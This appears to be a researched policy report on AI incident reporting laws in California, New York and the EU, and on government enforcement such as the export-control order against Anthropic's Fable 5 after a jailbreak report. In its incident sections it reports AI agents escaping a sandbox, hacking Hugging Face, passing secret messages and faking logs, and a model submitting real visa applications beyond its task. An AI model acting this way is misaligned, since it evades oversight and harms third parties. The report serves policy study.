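# How AI safety disclosures to governments affect enforcement and the incentive to report

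## Who tells the government what, and what it can do with it

A safety disclosure is information about an AI model's dangerous capabilities, flaws or incidents that someone gives to a government body, either voluntarily or because they are required to. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The law calls these companies frontier developers and defines them by the computing power they use in training and sometimes by their revenue. They train and test their models in private, often for months before anyone outside can use them, so governments depend on disclosures for most of what they know about unreleased models.

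In 2026, several governments took enforcement actions (formal uses of government power against a company) after receiving information of this kind. The US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, and California sued OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded internal records from both companies. Governments need candid reports to know where to act, but each time they act on one, they may discourage others from reporting.

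A disclosure may describe a capability that a model has shown in testing, such as finding security holes in software. It may also describe a flaw in the model's safeguards, often a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block), or an incident, meaning something a model has actually done. In October 2026, three federal agencies concerned with technical standards and computer security defined one type of incident, the "control incident", in voluntary guidance that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. In a control incident, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. An event that only came close is a near-miss. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, contrasts control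 incidents with jailbreaks, in which someone is trying to make the system misbehave.

### Five sources of disclosure

The first source is a report that the law requires. Legislators list the events that companies must report, and a company's lawyers and safety staff judge whether a given event fits the list. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The list can be narrower than an outsider would guess. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. A developer knows more about its own incidents than anyone else because it holds the logs. It may give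 the state evidence against itself by filing a report, but it risks a penalty if it fails to file one that the law requires.

A developer may also disclose an incident voluntarily when no law requires it. Its executives decide whether and when to do so, and in how much detail. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Officials want self-disclosures because an outsider could hardly reconstruct a sequence like this one. Companies hesitate to make them because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the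 time, all of which a regulator or plaintiff would otherwise have to investigate to learn.

Companies that do disclose incidents often do so late. OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of agent escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Some of that delay is innocent, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it only in late September.

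A partner report comes from another company that hosts, sells, funds or tests the developer's model. The partner is typically a large cloud provider that rents out computing power, offers the model to its own customers and sometimes owns a stake in the developer. Its staff can watch the model in use and try to break it, but they did not train it and may not know which weaknesses the developer has already found or fixed. The partner's management decides whether to report, and its motives are mixed. A report may damage the business relationship and lower the value of an investment, but it may also protect the partner from blame for what it sells, or hurt a competitor. The leading case is Amazon's report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which preceded an export-control order.

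Outside evaluators, whose main business is testing models, include private firms and government bodies, chiefly the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators therefore know more about what a model can do at its worst than about what the public version will do for an ordinary user. When a government body does the testing, the government already has the findings, but a private firm has to decide whether to report them and may lose a client if it does. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the large AI companies can limit such firms' access and do without their evaluations.

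Whistleblowing is when current or former workers disclose information about their organisation without its authorisation. The decision to disclose is made by one person, who may know things that test results don't contain, such as which warnings managers heard and which checks a team skipped before a launch, but who seldom has the complete record. That person risks their job and career, and possibly a lawsuit from the employer. Insiders have also spoken publicly to Congress. The witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), included William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the panel as people who had seen at first hand how the companies dealt with safety.

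Beyond these five, GovAI also lists independent researchers and the companies that rogue agents had breached as sources that bring problems to light.

### Who receives the information

Some government bodies that receive AI safety disclosures can only gather information or run tests, while others can force a company to hand over records, restrict its product or take it to court.

| Recipient | What it does with information | Power over a developer |
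|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers | None |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives critical safety incident reports under SB 53 | None of its own; the state's attorney general brings penalty cases |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the US Commerce Department | Assesses risks to national security | Can impose export controls |
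| FTC | Investigates possible harm to consumers | Can demand records and testimony, and sue |
| State attorneys general | Investigate breaches of state law | Can issue subpoenas and sue |
| EU AI Office, in the European Commission | Supervises the makers of general-purpose models | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine |

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026, after President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Developers take part in its work voluntarily. The federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026)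 reported in August.

A newer recipient is the White House Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Trump set up the task force in October 2026 and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It has told developers to report incidents to the government, but it does not bring cases. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

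In Washington, the bodies that receive AI safety disclosures have close ties to those that enforce the law. CAISSI is in the same department as the export-control bureau, and evaluators from other agencies may join its tests. On the SI Force, the defence official Emil Michael is designing the channel through which developers will send early warnings of breaches and jailbreaks, while Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, leads the committee on law enforcement. Developers will therefore be sending warnings to a body whose leaders include the head of an enforcement agency. The Justice Department has since formed its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI. That task force is also the department's main contact with the SI Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

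### The powers themselves

An export control is a legal restriction on giving a technology to people abroad or to foreign nationals inside the country. A company usually needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before a transfer, and it breaks the law if it goes ahead without one. For an AI model, the restriction may cover the developer's own foreign engineers as well as foreign customers inside the country. A developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to close the model to everyone. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that two members of Congress cited the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 when they proposed an emergency shutdown law in July 2026.

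A civil investigative demand is a compulsory request for documents or testimony that an agency issues before any lawsuit. Journalists often call it a subpoena, as in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demand is not an accusation, and the agency may close the matter without bringing a case. But the company cannot simply decline, because the agency can ask a court to enforce the demand.

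If the FTC does sue, it usually alleges unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive when a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC has used this authority against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In an AI case, a safety disclosure could be useful evidence of deception because it may show what the company knew when it advertised its safeguards. States have similar laws. California's covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's suit against OpenAI combines a claim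 under that law with a public nuisance claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

### The gap in federal law

No general federal statute requires an AI developer to report dangerous model behaviour. An explainer that the broadcaster CNA carried in September 2026 describes the reporting rules and enforcement powers that exist instead. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The FTC can act on false safety claims, and the Justice Department could try to show that a developer knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime.

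Each of these laws requires disclosure only under certain conditions, and a model's behaviour in a test may not meet them. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has learned to deceive the software that monitors it. If no data has leaked and no investors or customers have been harmed, the developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone outside the company, even though few disclosures would be more useful to a regulator.

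A federal rule on cyber incidents, likely to take effect in early 2027, will close only part of the gap in AI incident reporting. It will give companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. But the rule covers only incidents that harm computer systems or the information on them, so it would not require a company to report a model that deceives its testers without breaking into anything.

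The White House has spoken as though developers already had a duty to report incidents. In October the SI Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but it gave no way to check compliance and no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton said the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In mid-November Michael was still describing progress on the standards.

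Congress has several proposals before it. A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The broader FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with published risk plans and independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its two sponsors was still rewriting it at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

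Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give outside evaluators 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent grave risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only that department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

### From report to enforcement

A disclosure leads to an enforcement action in four steps: information arrives, someone passes it on, someone judges it serious, and an agency uses a power. Each step depends on a person's choice. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larch is about to release a model and hires a small testing firm to examine it. One of the testers finds a jailbreak in which she words her request as a maintenance ticket and the model writes code that would shut down the pumps of a city waterworks. The jailbreak works in 3 out of 20 tries.

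A source decides whether to tell the government, which body to tell and how much to include. The firm could tell only Larch and leave it to fix the flaw. The firm's director doubts that Larch will delay the launch, so she also sends CAISSI a two-page note.

The recipient then decides whether to pass the information on, to whom and in what form. CAISI cannot restrict anything itself. An official there could first repeat the test or ask Larch for its side, but he is in a hurry and sends a one-paragraph summary to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The summary mentions the waterworks but leaves out the 3-in-20 figure.

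Officials at the bureau judge how serious the matter is, and their judgment depends largely on the standard they choose. One asks what such code could do to a city. Another asks whether older models that anyone can download already write the same code, in which case restricting Larch's model would gain little. The summary has enough information to answer only the first question. When somebody finally calls Larch, it says it can have a fix ready in four days.

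Finally, the officials decide which power to use, if any. They could ask Larch to hold the release until the fix works. They could refer the matter to the FTC, which might send a civil investigative demand to find out whether Larch had advertised the model as safe for public utilities. Instead the bureau imposes a licence requirement, the fastest measure it has. Larch cuts off its overseas customers that evening and hires a different testing firm when the contract comes up for renewal.

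## What developers must report by law

No law required anyone in the Larch example to tell the government about the jailbreak, but the testing firm's director chose to. Even California, which has the country's first law on reporting AI incidents, would not have required Larch to report it, because the state's list of reportable events does not include flaws that nobody has exploited. California, New York and the European Union each require the biggest developers to report certain incidents. Their laws cover much the same companies but differ considerably in which events count and when the time limit for reporting begins.

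### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that the law filled a gap left by Congress. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws.

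A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it happened while the company was using the model internally. The public can file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity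 Integration Center*, but the statute requires the office to review only developers' reports.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves, large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and their results.

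The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, but the statute doesn't define "discover". A guide for company lawyers on Mondaq advises them to define it themselves. Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on 1 March, the security team traces them to a model on 15 March, and the lawyers conclude on 5 April that the event was a critical safety incident. The deadline could be 16 March, 30 March or 20 April, depending on which of these the company treats as the discovery.

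SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal standard, including a guidance document, in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. If the SI Force's reporting standards are strict enough, California could designate them. A developer that opted in would then break state law by ignoring them and could face a state penalty, although the SI Force has not set one itself.

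### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The final version adopts California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and aligns some key definitions with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, even if the developer has its headquarters elsewhere.

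Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. In Hochul's original announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the 72 hours began when a company determined that an incident had occurred. The department now counts either from then or from when the company learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company can therefore no longer postpone the deadline by delaying its own determination. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, and must still report to DIGIT.

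Penalties under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state, which may act against those that don't, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

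The EU AI Act reaches further down the range of models. Its reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

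- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires developers to report without undue delay but sets no number of days. Specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply. A developer that has signed the Code sends a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google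 signed the Code, and Meta declined. A company that has not signed still has to report under the Act, but it must show in some other way that it does so without undue delay.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
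| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident |
| Clock starts | On "discovering" the incident | On determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | On awareness of the model's involvement |
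| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour warnings go to a suitable authority) | DIGIT (24-hour warnings go to a suitable authority) | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A 3% fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million, which is 600 times the most that California can recover for one violation.

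### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view that the intrusion fell short of the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and understanding the state's view requires checking the intrusion against each one.

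*Access to model weights.* Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Under this heading of SB 53, a developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, a rule the San Francisco Public Press summarised as "no harm, no need to report". A spy could copy an unreleased model, which seems to be the kind of case the rule was written for, and the developer would have nothing to report under this heading until somebody was injured or killed. Nobody was hurt when AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents stole credentials, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The part of SB 53 that protects employees uses a wider definition, in which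 damage to property is enough.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the harm was far below these thresholds, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards them.

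*Loss of control.* OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this heading also requires death or bodily injury.

*Deception of the developer.* The statute requires no injury when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". METR, a non-profit that investigated the incident, reported in late August that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception, and OpenAI's monitoring was at least one of its targets. But the deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

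KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law didn't cover the incident because OpenAI was running a safety test, which the evaluation exclusion exempts. The statute's words don't fully support that reading. They exclude only tests meant to draw out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED also notes that OpenAI told the models to hack but didn't tell them to leave the sandbox.

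The condition about catastrophic risk is the one the incident is more likely not to meet. One could argue that agents that break into another company and falsify their logs have shown the kind of behaviour the statute treats as a source of catastrophes. OpenAI could answer that the damage was small and that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. The statute doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't define the baseline for an increase in risk or how large an increase must be to count as material.

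Snow also gave his answer before METR published its findings about the logs. But the office did not seem inclined to reconsider. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The four definitions also narrow the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has already happened, so the rule covers an emergency that has not yet harmed anyone only if it meets the definition involving deception.

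Legislators knew that SB 53 was a limited law. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though nobody can test that now and he has an obvious interest in saying so. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, but its review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

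### OpenAI's request for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company's post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, asked for the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. A serious incident would mean conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

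The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident but may be too narrow. It would probably miss the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government website and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because both channels were open to the public. It would also exclude a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. The post also calls for monitoring but doesn't explicitly call for reporting. A developer could monitor its models as the law required, see one break into another company's systems, and still not have to report it to the state unless legislators tied the new definition to the existing reporting duty.

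No amendment seems to have followed the request. The legislature's session ended ten days later, on 31 August, and a Carnegie study in November still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had to secure.

### Whether outsiders can check compliance

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has reported incidents as required, because the reports are confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with only anonymous, combined figures. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

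A duty to publish should be easier to check, and in September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, tried to check OpenAI's compliance. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, which committed it to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with documents that contained no risk tiers.

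OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices line up with legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. Loss of control was also the category in which OpenAI's models had just raised the most concern.

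The Midas Project found a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it published without using inside information, which suggests that outsiders can check a duty to publish, at least to some extent. But only someone with access to OpenAI's records could determine the reason for the gap. If OpenAI never assessed loss of control, it broke its own framework. If it did the assessment but left out the summary, it may have broken the rule on transparency reports. It might also have done equivalent work under another name, in which case the dispute is over whether that work was enough.

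The Midas Project can't take the matter to court either, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI rests on other state laws, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions no claim under SB 53.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks has another weakness. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that publishes three assessments may be in breach if it promised four, but not if it promised three. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by promising more detail than it delivered, and a careful lawyer at another company might conclude that a vague framework is safest.

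*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, addresses how much detail to demand, among other questions. It argues that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This approach is meant to give legislators evidence before they commit to stricter rules that may soon be out of date. The study says that choices California makes now, such as how to sort incoming information about incidents, will shape its handling of AI risks for years. It also calls for the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

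Three people who worked on the study have since joined organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has taken a senior post at Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Michael Chen, another writer, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The study discloses all three moves. They don't make its argument wrong, but they are relevant to its favourable view of a law that leaves companies to write their own safety rules.

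So far, the law is weaker on checking reports than on requiring them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but it doesn't require outside audits or expressly give the office power to inspect a developer's logs. Outsiders learned about the faked logs at OpenAI because the company let investigators in, on the condition that they not examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

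### What a duty changes

SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer not to report a critical safety incident, even if the incident does no further harm. Without such a duty, a developer that stays silent breaks no reporting rule, though it may still be liable in other ways. The duty also means that an engineer who knows about an unreported critical safety incident knows about a breach of the statute, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report one.

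The fine alone probably gives a large company little incentive to report. Suppose Larch is large enough for the penalty to apply and expects a report to delay its launch by a month, costing $20 million. If it thinks the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident it has hidden, the expected fine is at most $100,000. A European fine would be a much stronger incentive, and so might the lawsuit and publicity that come with being caught.

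These reporting duties depend on the company recognising that they apply. That is hard to dispute when a model's escape has killed someone. But when a model has deceived its developer, the company's own lawyers decide in private whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the state is unlikely to hear of it if they decide that it didn't. New York's reasonable-belief rule stops a company from delaying that decision, but the company still has to interpret the definition.

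California's reporting form requires the developer to state why the incident qualifies, which gives its lawyers another reason to decide against filing. To report a doubtful case as a precaution, a company must argue in writing that its own model has made a catastrophe more likely, and send that argument to an office that may pass it on to the federal government.

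## A partner's report: Amazon and the order against Claude Fable 5

The reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act fall on the company that makes a model, so they don't require a cloud provider or investor to report a flaw it finds in another company's model. In June 2026 Amazon nevertheless told federal officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. About a day later the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both for all users worldwide. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

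The government's letters and Anthropic's statements are on the record. Journalists learned about most of the phone calls from officials and company insiders who spoke anonymously.

### Before the launch

Anthropic had said repeatedly that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release. In April it gave the first of them to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon, so they could patch holes in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, called Glasswing, grew and damaged the government's trust in the company. The administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later added about 50 others, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off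 a telecoms company when the government asked. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before Amazon called anyone.

Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose.

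Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test the safeguards before launch. But on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process in which developers would show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic welcomed the order and then launched before the process existed, which probably added to officials' frustration, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

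Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. But Anthropic had launched the model on a Tuesday and officials heard about the flaw that Thursday, so Anthropic had at most two days to deal with it before they knew.

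On that Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call they had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-driven hacking posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. This version comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon.

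That evening and the next morning, at least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios, which does not name the companies or describe what they had found. CyberScoop reports that a second security researcher had claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of top White House officials.

One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining what the threat was. The deadline passed at 2:30 with the models still online. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the export-control letter, but it was summarising Axios, so Axios's timing is more likely to be right.

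Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction and told him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm. Amodei read it, realised he would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. An unnamed US official gave this account of the two calls in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

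### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not mention American users. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. If a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa used Fable 5 at her desk in San Francisco, the Commerce Department would treat that as an export to Canada.

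Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users, and Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties for breaking the order. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, so some of the engineers who might have fixed the flaw could no longer use the model.

Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order formally changed little for people in rival countries. It mainly affected allies, foreigners living in the United States, and the Americans who lost access along with them. If the official's account of Lutnick's reply is accurate, the government used an export control to get the models withdrawn.

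### The legal form of the order

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transfer. The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The bureau can issue them quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order against Anthropic and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say in an ordinary licence application.

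Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

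Either ground required the department to treat access to an AI model as an export, which it had not done before. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if the customers received no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website. Congress has also been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

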